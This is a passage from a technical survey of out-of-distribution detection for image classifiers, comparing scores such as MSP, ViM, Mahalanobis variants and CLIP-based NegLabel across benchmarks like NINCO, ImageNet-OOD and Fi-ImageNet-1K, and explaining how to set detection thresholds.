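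ImageNet-OOD contains no living things, which could also explain why the advantage disappeared. NINCO can test this explanation because most of its classes are living things. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a ResNet-50 on both NINCO and OpenImage-O. ViM scored higher than the MSP on OpenImage-O (90.5% vs. 84.9%) but lower on NINCO (78.6% vs. 80.0%). The absence of living things is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the advantage disappeared.

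ReAct's poor results call for more caution because its performance depends heavily on where it caps the representation. Yang and colleagues used the settings that each method's inventors recommended, and ReAct's low average over 13 networks may partly reflect a cap that didn't suit some of them. In Guglielmo and Masana's tests on a single ResNet-50, ReAct reached 81.7% on NINCO, ahead of the MSP.

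Every score falls below 50% against sketches. ViM's 31.8% means that in about 68% of pairs, a sketch of a known object gets a lower score than a photograph of an unknown one. A new-class detector used on a mixture of sketches and photographs would therefore reject many known objects before the new ones.

MSP was the best score for detecting failures in every comparison. When the images were sketches of known objects and photographs of new ones, its AUROC for failures was 76.8%, compared with 72.6% for Max-Logit and 64.7% for ViM.

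### Why Max-Logit gains on one goal and loses on the other

On ImageNet-OOD, Max-Logit is slightly better than the MSP at detecting new classes but 2.8 points worse at detecting failures. This is odd at first sight, because both goals require the detector to reject every unknown image. The difference comes from known images that the classifier gets wrong. Yang and colleagues separated the groups and measured the AUROC for each pair:

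| Comparison | MSP | Max-Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled known images against unknown images | 86.9% | 86.3% |
| Misclassified known images against unknown images | 54.7% | 61.8% |
| Correctly labelled known images against misclassified ones | 86.4% | 77.7% |

New-class detection uses the first two rows. If the classifier labels a share a of the known images correctly, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{new}} = a\,A_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

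where $A_{\text{correct}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ are the values in those rows. With an accuracy of 76%, about that of a ResNet-50, the MSP gets 0.76 × 86.9 + 0.24 × 54.7 = 79.2%, and Max-Logit gets 0.76 × 86.3 + 0.24 × 61.8 = 80.4%. Max-Logit is slightly worse on the correctly labelled images, so its whole gain comes from ranking misclassified known images higher.

Failure detection uses the first and third rows, because the detector should accept only images that the classifier labels correctly. At 76% accuracy, the classifier mislabels 12,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet-1K validation images. The detector should reject these and the 31,807 images in ImageNet-OOD, so 27% of the images to reject are misclassified ImageNet-1K images and 73% are from ImageNet-OOD. With these weights, the MSP gets 0.73 × 86.9 + 0.27 × 86.4 = 86.8%, and Max-Logit gets 0.73 × 86.3 + 0.27 × 77.7 = 84.0%.

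For example, a picture of a dog that fits two similar breeds can have a high Max-Logit but an MSP of only 50%. Max-Logit is better for deciding whether the picture shows a known kind of object. But the classifier will often pick the wrong breed, and only the MSP reflects that risk.

### Tests of changed appearance from 2026

Guglielmo and Masana repeated the full-spectrum test on ImageNet. In this test, corrupted images, renditions and newly collected photographs of trained classes also count as known. The table shows their AUROC results for a ResNet-50, averaged over two near sets (SSB-hard and NINCO) and three far sets. GradNorm is a score based on the size of the gradients an image produces in the network.

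| Score | Near, ordinary test | Near, full-spectrum | Far, ordinary test | Far, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 56.6% | 89.5% | 73.4% |
| ViM | 72.1% | 52.5% | 92.7% | 80.1% |
| ReAct | 77.4% | 59.9% | 93.7% | 82.8% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |

On the near sets, Energy and ViM each lose more than 19 points and the MSP loses about 15, which fits the pattern that Yang and colleagues found. On the far sets, ViM and ReAct stay well ahead of the MSP even after the change. But the far sets differ from ImageNet in style as well as content, so responding to appearance can still help a score there.

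GradNorm is an exception. It loses only about ten points on the near sets and scores higher than the MSP. It seems to respond less to style, but it is also weaker at finding new objects among ordinary photographs. On ImageNet-OOD with a ResNet-50, Yang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 73.8% for GradNorm and 79.2% for the MSP.

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured the response to style directly in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They again used a ResNet-50 and treated renditions of known objects as images to *detect*. ViM separated these renditions from ordinary photographs with an AUROC of 87.9%, compared with 72.1% for new objects in the near sets. Energy reached 87.0% for renditions and 75.9% for new objects. The gap was much smaller for the MSP, at 80.5% and 76.0%, while GradNorm had a lower AUROC for renditions (69.7%)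 than for new objects (73.0%).

Mondal and colleagues regard these high figures as a success because they want a detector to flag changed appearance too. That aim is reasonable for monitoring but less convincing for catching individual mistakes. ViM detected the changed style better than the MSP did, but it was worse at identifying the classifier's mistakes. When Yang and colleagues combined ImageNet-R with ImageNet-OOD and scored the detectors on flagging only wrong labels, ViM had an AUROC of 67.1% and the MSP 76.1%.

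The response to appearance also depends on the kind of change. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, none of the 21 detectors in Mondal and colleagues' comparison reached 59%. Gabetni and colleagues found that most detectors scored between 54% and 59% on ImageNet-V2 and on GenImage, a set of AI-generated images. Some changes even raise the scores. Pictures of trained classes made by BigGAN, an image generator, tended to score as more familiar than real photographs, with an AUROC of 41.4% for the MSP and 38.3% for ViM.

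### Newer networks and CLIP

Guglielmo and Masana's full-spectrum results come from a ResNet-50, and so do the results from Mondal and colleagues. That network is close to the ones that Yang and colleagues used. Other networks can change the ranking of the scores completely. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) compares Energy and ViM on several ImageNet classifiers, with these AUROC results on NINCO:

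| Network | Energy | ViM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.7% | 78.6% |
| ResNet-50 V2 (same design, newer training recipe) | 54.7% | 73.6% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 66.0% | 85.8% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 64.1% | 84.5% |

The two scores are almost equal on the older ResNet-50, but ViM is about 20 points ahead on the others. So the finding that newer scores bring almost no benefit for new classes, which came from the networks of 2023, doesn't hold for these newer networks. The switch to transformers can't fully explain the change, since ResNet-50 V2 has the same design as the original. The known images were ordinary photographs, so these figures don't show whether ViM still responds more to style than to new objects on the newer networks.

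Training also affects how well a detector finds new objects in street scenes. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares networks trained only on ImageNet with vision foundation models, which learn from broader data. The ImageNet networks were competitive at detecting fog and rain but worse at detecting unfamiliar objects. The study used the same detection techniques with both, so a weak response to new objects can come from the network as well as from the score.

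However, training a classifier to detect new objects can make it less accurate on known objects whose appearance has changed. Li and colleagues found this with a ResNet-18 trained using outlier exposure, which adds training images from outside the network's classes and rewards uncertain predictions on them. The training did improve detection of new classes on most test sets.

*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more even test for detectors based on CLIP. It splits the ImageNet-1K classes into 500 known and 500 unknown ones, with close relatives on opposite sides. For example, the dalmatian is known and the Great Pyrenees is unknown. Corrupted images, renditions and newly collected photographs are then added to both sides. The usual full-spectrum test includes such images only on the known side, so a score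 that responds to style is bound to do badly. In the new test, style alone gives little indication of which side an image belongs to.

All nine detectors still got worse, by between 3.7 and 7.3 percentage points. The best one, NegPrompt, fell from 81.0% to 75.1%. The order of the detectors hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two versions of the test. This suggests that a test with ordinary photographs is often enough to rank CLIP detectors, even though it overstates how well they work on varied images.

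The ranking did not hold for camera-trap photographs of wildlife. Noda and colleagues divided the animals in a collection of these photographs into known and unknown species, and included known species photographed at new locations. NegPrompt came last of the nine methods, with an AUROC of 57.6%. NegLabel came first with 78.7%, although it had been below average on both versions of the ImageNet test.

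## Choosing a detector, a model and a threshold

An operator who wants to reject unknown objects has to choose a network, a score to compute from it, and a threshold. The first two choices depend on each other, because a score that works well with one network can be nearly useless with another.

### Early attempts to beat the MSP on ImageNet-O

Hendrycks and colleagues tried a confidence branch, Max-Logit and rotation prediction as alternatives to the MSP on ImageNet-O. A confidence branch is an extra output that learns to estimate how reliable the network's answer is. In rotation prediction, the network also learns to recognise the angle of a rotated picture, which may be harder when the object is unfamiliar. The table gives the AUPR, whose chance level is 16.67%.

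| Method | Network | MSP | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence branch | ResNet | about 16% | 14.3% |
| Max-Logit | DenseNet-121 | 16.1% | 15.8% |
| Max-Logit | ResNeXt-101 | 20.5% | 20.6% |
| Rotation prediction | ResNet-50 | 16.2% | 16.2% |

None of the three methods helped much, and the confidence branch did worse than guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues left out ODIN because choosing its settings requires examples of unknown objects. They also left out outlier exposure, whose inventors had made it work on 64-pixel images but not on ImageNet-1K at 224 pixels.

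These results are now mainly of historical interest, because they come from networks trained only on ImageNet-1K and don't include any score that measures distance in the network's representation. Wang and colleagues later showed with ViM that such scores can do much better than the MSP on ImageNet-O.

### Feature-based scores and pre-training

*In or Out?* compares eleven scores on NINCO across many networks. Bitterwolf and colleagues computed FPR@95 separately for each of NINCO's 64 classes and averaged the results, so each class counts equally regardless of how many photographs it has.

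With the MSP, networks that were more accurate on known classes generally had lower error rates. This pattern disappeared with each network's best-performing score, which was almost always feature-based. Networks trained only on ImageNet-1K then all had about the same error rate, whatever their accuracy. Most of those pre-trained on ImageNet-21K improved far more. One of them, a version of BiT, had a modest accuracy of 82% and an unremarkable result with the MSP, but with ViM it beat every network trained on ImageNet-1K alone.

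Other kinds of pre-training helped less. Four transformers pre-trained with CLIP and an EfficientNet trained on 300 million additional images were among the most accurate networks in the comparison, but they were poor at detecting unknown objects. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing between pre-trained networks.

The best combination was the Mahalanobis score with a pre-trained ViT, but the same score often did badly with other networks. A variant called relative Mahalanobis was the best score or close to it for most networks. It subtracts the image's distance to the training images as a whole, so an image scores well only if it is closer to some class than to the training images in general.

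The averages hide large differences between classes. Even the best combination accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals and 91% of the cat-faced spiders, which people also find hard to distinguish from the trained classes "sea lion" and "barn spider". But it also accepted 84% of the doughnuts, which it tended to confuse with bagels, and 73% of the chicken quesadillas, which it confused with burritos. For anyone building a system for food photographs, those two figures are more useful than the average.

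### Has the network already seen the unknown objects?

Because ImageNet-O comes from ImageNet-21K, a network pre-trained on all of ImageNet-21K has already learned "photosphere" and "verdigris" as separate classes. Further training on ImageNet-1K removes these names from the class list, but the earlier layers can keep features that distinguish verdigris from a jigsaw puzzle, and a feature-based score can use them. The test then measures whether a detector can flag objects missing from the class list, which is easier than flagging objects the network has never seen.

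This may explain why EVA02-L, which was trained on the ImageNet-21K labels, does much better than DINOv3-7B on ImageNet-OOD but not on NINCO, which takes only one of its 64 classes from ImageNet-21K. Rozumnyi and colleagues' other results fit this pattern. EVA02-L's best FPR@95 was 12.6 percentage points lower than DINOv3-7B's on ImageNet-O, but slightly higher on Fi-ImageNet-1K.

The networks differ in many other ways, so this isn't proof. Bitterwolf and colleagues also found some evidence against it. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K helped about as much with the NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K as with the others.

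Broad pre-training helps an operator as long as the unknown objects in front of the camera are of kinds that appeared in the pre-training data. If they might be new products or newly discovered species, a broadly pre-trained network will probably detect them less well than its results on ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD suggest.

### Blank images

A covered lens or a broken sensor can produce a completely black, white or grey picture. A detector should reject it easily. Bitterwolf and colleagues included such pictures among 17 sets of simple artificial images, of 400 images each, and suggested that a detector fails a set if it accepts more than 10% of the images in it. The table shows the share accepted at the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of known images. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network.

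| Network | Score | Black | White | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K | MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ViT, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K | ViM | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| ViT, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K | Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K | MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K | ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K | Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% |

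ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several of the 17 sets on at least 21 of 26 networks. These scores did best on photographs of unknown objects but were among the worst on artificial images that show no object. The MSP also had failures, such as accepting 60.5% of the images in one of the other artificial sets when used with a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K.

A feature-based score may still be usable despite this weakness, because a program can detect a blank frame by checking whether its pixels vary. But the operator has to know that this check is necessary, and a test using only photographs would not reveal the need for it.

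### The best results in 2026

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 scores. With the best of them, EVA02-L had an FPR@95 of 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1K, compared with 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD. DINOv3-7B had the lowest rate on Fi-ImageNet-1K of their eight trained classifiers, at 64.4%, so the best of these detectors still accepted almost two thirds of the unknown objects in that set.

The table gives FPR@95 on Fi-ImageNet-1K for some of the scores. Mahalanobis++ is a version of the Mahalanobis score that first scales every representation to the same length.

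| Network | MSP | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis++ | Best of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.8% | 91.0% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.3% | 69.2% | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 77.3% | 75.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| EVA02-L | 70.5% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 80.2% | 93.0% | 64.4% | 64.4% |

A detector that scores images at random would accept 95% of the unknown images at this threshold. With DINOv3-7B, the original Mahalanobis score did hardly better than chance, while the relative version with scaling had the lowest acceptance rate in the table. Some scores did worse than chance, such as ReAct with ResNet-50, which accepted 96.9% of the images.

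Relative Mahalanobis++ was the best score, or within 2.3 points of the best, on all eight networks. This and the results on NINCO make it a sensible first choice, provided that something else catches blank images. An operator has to choose one score in advance and should expect slightly worse results than the "best of 21" figures, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the winner for each test set after seeing the results. For EVA02-L, the winner was Mahalanobis++ on NINCO but NECO, another feature-based score, on ImageNet-OOD.

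A better network helps much more with some unknown objects than with others. Replacing ResNet-50 with EVA02-L lowers the best FPR@95 by 42.5 points on NINCO and by 45.3 points on ImageNet-OOD, but by only 15.2 points on Fi-ImageNet-1K, where more than half of the objects are close relatives of a trained class. The upgrade would therefore help little with a task such as telling weasels from tayras.

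### Naming the unknown objects

A vision-language model such as CLIP offers another way to find unknown objects, because it can compare a picture with any words. It converts the image x into a list of numbers h(x), and each piece of text into a list t of the same length. Both have length 1, so their product $h(x)^\top t$ measures how well they match. The model's equivalent of an exponentiated logit is

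$$a(x,t)=\exp\!\left(\frac{h(x)^\top t}{\tau}\right)$$

with a temperature τ of 0.01. Using only the names of the known classes gives an ordinary classifier, and the MSP of that classifier is a score that researchers call MCM.

MCM has the same problem as any softmax over a fixed list. Using CLIP ViT-B/16 and the 1,000 ImageNet-1K names, Liang and colleagues measured MCM's FPR@95 at 79.7% on NINCO, 75.9% on ImageNet-O and 81.0% on ImageNet-OOD. Their score, LogitGap, lowered these rates by only three to five points. Shortening the list to 100 ImageNet classes helped much more, with MCM's rates falling to between 48% and 52%. An operator who needs only a few classes should therefore give the model only those names.

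NegLabel, a method that Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested, adds names of things that are *not* known classes. Let K(x) be the sum of a(x,t) over all the known names, and U(x) the sum over all the added ones. The score is the known names' share of the total:

$$s(x)=\frac{K(x)}{K(x)+U(x)}$$

Suppose a photograph of a tayra matches "weasel" at 0.30 and the only other known name, "badger", at 0.25. With these two names, the model gives "weasel" a confidence of 99.3%. If "tayra" is added to the list and matches at 0.31, confidence in "weasel" falls to 27% for the same photograph and model, because the added name takes most of the total.

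The difficulty is choosing the words. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared several lists on Fi-ImageNet-1K:

| Added names | FPR@95, SigLIP2-g | FPR@95, mean of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores) | 71.8% | 77.8% |
| 5,000 WordNet entries unlike the known names | 68.9% | 74.6% |
| About 19,600 generated names of similar classes | 51.3% | 58.6% |
| The true names of the unknown objects | 6.0% | 13.8% |

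SigLIP2-g is a large vision-language model. For the third row, Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model for 20 close relatives of each known class and removed any that were themselves known classes. The WordNet list does badly because it contains the entries *least* similar to the known names, so it tends to leave out the close relatives that make up much of this test set.

The drop from 51.3% to 6.0% shows that most of the remaining errors come from words missing from the vocabulary. SigLIP2-g represents the images well enough to match most of them with the right words once those words are added. This agrees with Li and colleagues' oracle test on DINOv2, in which the representation contained much more information than the detectors could use.

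However, the 6.0% error rate depends on a list that no operator would have, because it consists of the 522 labels that the annotators gave to the test images. An operator who knew in advance which unknown objects would appear could add them to the classifier as classes. A practical list also needs thousands of names of objects that are not in the test images, and some of these will match pictures of known objects by accident. Those matches lower the scores of known images, which forces the operator to lower the threshold.

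The test set may also favour text-based methods. GPT-5.4, which helped the annotators identify the objects, also generated the lists of similar classes. Objects that language models can name are therefore probably more common in the test than they would be in front of a camera.

### Which names help with which objects

Generated names of close relatives are less useful when the unknown objects are not close relatives. On the iNaturalist plants, the average FPR@95 over the eight models was 1.2% with the WordNet list and 40.4% with the generated names. Combining the two lists gave the lowest average on NINCO (40.7%), ImageNet-OOD (53.6%) and ImageNet-O (47.6%).

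Using more names does not always help either. On NINCO, the error rate fell from 49.9% with five generated names per class to 40.6% with 60. On Fi-ImageNet-1K, it levelled off near 59% with 20 to 40 names per class and rose to 60.9% when Rozumnyi and colleagues used every name they had generated.

The best approach therefore depends on which unknown objects the operator expects. On Fi-ImageNet-1K, SigLIP2-g with generated names (51.3%, where lower is better) beats the best trained classifier (64.4%). On NINCO, EVA02-L's 16.9% is far better than the 40.7% average for vision-language models using the combined list, although that average includes some weak models.

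Text-based methods also depend on the vision-language model being familiar with the kind of picture tested. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested CLIP ViT-B/16 on satellite photographs, with some types of land use as known classes and others as unknown. MCM had an AUROC of 71.9%, and adding WordNet names lowered it to 65.9%. On pictures of textures, adding the names lowered it from 61.8% to 55.0%.

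Their own method, COOkeD, averages the class probabilities of three classifiers: an ordinary one trained on the known images, CLIP with the class names, and a single layer trained on CLIP's representation. With a ResNet-50 as the ordinary classifier, it raised the AUROC on the satellite photographs to 92.5%. On ImageNet-1K, the gain over ResNet-50's MSP was 8.3 points on the far sets but only 0.3 points on the near ones. A larger version of CLIP increased the near gain to 5.7 points. The method runs two large networks on every image, which may be too slow for a small device.

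### Asking a multimodal model for "none of the above"

An operator could offer a multimodal language model "none of the above" as a choice, but some models rarely choose it. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested this with photographs of birds and dogs and with answer options that did not name the species or breed. The researchers removed the correct option, so "none of the above" was the only right answer out of four. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it for 3.2% of the birds and 3.8% of the dogs, far below the 25% that guessing would give. InternVL2.5-8B chose it for 17.7% of the birds and 33.5% of the dogs.

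*When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) describes a similar problem with questions about videos. Six models were almost as confident in a wrong option after the right one was removed as they had been with the right one available, and they gave "none of the above" very little probability. The researchers tested one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with "none of the above" in each of the four positions, and the model still failed to choose it. The models seem to pick the best match among the substantive options, much as a classifier with a fixed list of labels does.

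These figures are mostly for small open models, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. They also come from questions with three wrong answers rather than a list of 1,000 classes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used the full ImageNet-1K list, but its prompt asked for exactly one name from the list and offered no way to decline. When a model gave a name that was not on the list, Kisel and colleagues replaced it with the most similar name that was, which raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 71.4% to 74.4% on their corrected labels. That is reasonable when every image shows a known object, but an operator looking for unknown objects might want to keep the original answer, since it could correctly name an unlisted object.

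Kisel and colleagues found no valid label for 1,345 of the 31,250 images and counted any answer to those as correct, so their accuracy figures don't show how well the models handle unknown objects.

Even a good result with "none of the above" might not carry over to everyday use. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) points out that an explicit option like this tests whether a model can judge a question unanswerable when prompted to, not whether it declines on its own. This objection matters less for an automatic sorting system than for a chatbot, because the sorting system's operator writes the prompt and can always include the option.

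### Training with examples of unknown objects

Instead of changing the score, an operator can show the network unknown objects during training. Outlier exposure does this by adding a second term to the loss:

$$L=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\ell(f(x),y)}_{\text{known images}}+\alpha\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\ell(f(x'),u)}_{\text{outliers}}$$

The first term trains the network f to predict the correct label y for each known image x. The second trains it to give all classes equal probabilities u for an outlier x'. The constant α sets the weight of the second term. This directly trains the network to have low confidence on objects outside the class list, which the MSP relies on.

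It can work very well. Liang and colleagues report results for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over six sets of unknown images. Outlier exposure lowered the average FPR@95 from 37.2% to 14.9%. But the effect varied widely between the sets:

| Unknown images | Ordinary training, MSP | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (small photographs) | 43.3% | 2.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.8% | 1.1% |
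| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 53.1% | 35.8% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 23.6% | 25.9% |

Li and colleagues also found no benefit on MNIST. They suggest that handwritten digits differ too much from the natural photographs used as outliers.

Their ResNet-18 also lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy on known objects with a changed appearance, and some accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. An outdoor camera system, which has to recognise the same objects in rain and at night, could lose more than it gains. Both experiments used small images and ten known classes, so they don't show how large the benefit or the loss would be on ImageNet-1K.

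Another option is to add an "unknown" class and train it on outliers. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class, and tested it on the other classes of CIFAR-100. The network put bottles and cans in the unknown class because they resemble cups. It did much worse on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers.

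This was a hard test because it used only two examples of unknown things. A larger collection would cover more, but no collection can cover everything, and the objects most likely to be missing are those nobody thought of. NegLabel has the same limitation, but its examples are words, which are much easier to collect than photographs. An added class is better suited to a factory where the same few foreign objects keep turning up than to a car, which may encounter something different every day.

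### Setting the threshold

Suppose a camera takes 10,000 pictures, 100 of which show unknown objects, and the operator sets the threshold to accept 95% of known images. The detector then rejects 5% of the 9,900 known images, which is 495 false alarms. FPR@95 is the percentage of unknown objects it wrongly accepts at this threshold. With an FPR@95 of 18%, about what EVA02-L achieves on NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, the detector catches 82 of the 100 unknown objects. At 65%, EVA02-L's rate on Fi-ImageNet-1K, it catches 35.

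| | FPR@95 of 18% | FPR@95 of 65% | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown images caught | 82 | 35 | 100 |
| Known images rejected | 495 | 495 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 14.2% | 6.6% | 16.8% |
| Unknown images among those accepted | 18 of 9,423 | 65 of 9,470 | 0 of 9,405 |

Even a detector that caught every unknown object would be wrong in five out of six alarms, because the threshold itself produces 495 false ones. If π is the share of unknown images, r the share of known images that the detector rejects, and f its false positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

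$$\frac{\pi(1-f)}{\pi(1-f)+(1-\pi)r}$$

When unknown objects are rare, reducing r usually raises this share more than reducing f. If the operator accepts 99% of known images, the false alarms fall from 495 to 99. The detector will also catch fewer unknown objects, but if it still caught 50, a third of its alarms would be correct. The problem is much smaller when unknown objects are common. If 1,000 of the 10,000 pictures showed unknown objects, the shares at the usual threshold would be 65% for the first detector and 44% for the second.

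Whether 14% is good enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. With the first detector, a person checks 577 pictures to find 82 unknown objects, or about seven pictures per object, compared with about 15 for the second. Checking seven pictures is worthwhile to find a foreign object in a bag of food, but it may be too much work for sorting holiday photographs. Some of the false alarms are also useful, because the classifier has often mislabelled the known images that get low scores.

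The operator can set the threshold using known images alone, but needs enough of them. With 500 images, the standard error of the accepted share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times0.05}{500}}\approx 1.0 \text{ percentage point}$$

so a threshold meant to accept 95% may really accept anything from 93% to 97%. For the camera above, that is the difference between about 300 and 700 false alarms. The images should come from the camera itself, in all the conditions in which it will work. A threshold based on ImageNet photographs could reject far more than 5% of known objects at night or in fog.

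The false positive rate is harder to estimate because it depends on which unknown objects appear. If 80 of the 100 are as easy as those in NINCO and 20 are as hard as those in Fi-ImageNet-1K, EVA02-L's detector will catch about 73. The operator can check such a guess by having a person examine a random sample of the accepted pictures, since the alarms don't include the unknown objects that the detector missed. The sample has to be large because, with 18 unknown images among 9,423 accepted ones, a person would look at about 500 pictures, on average, to find the first.
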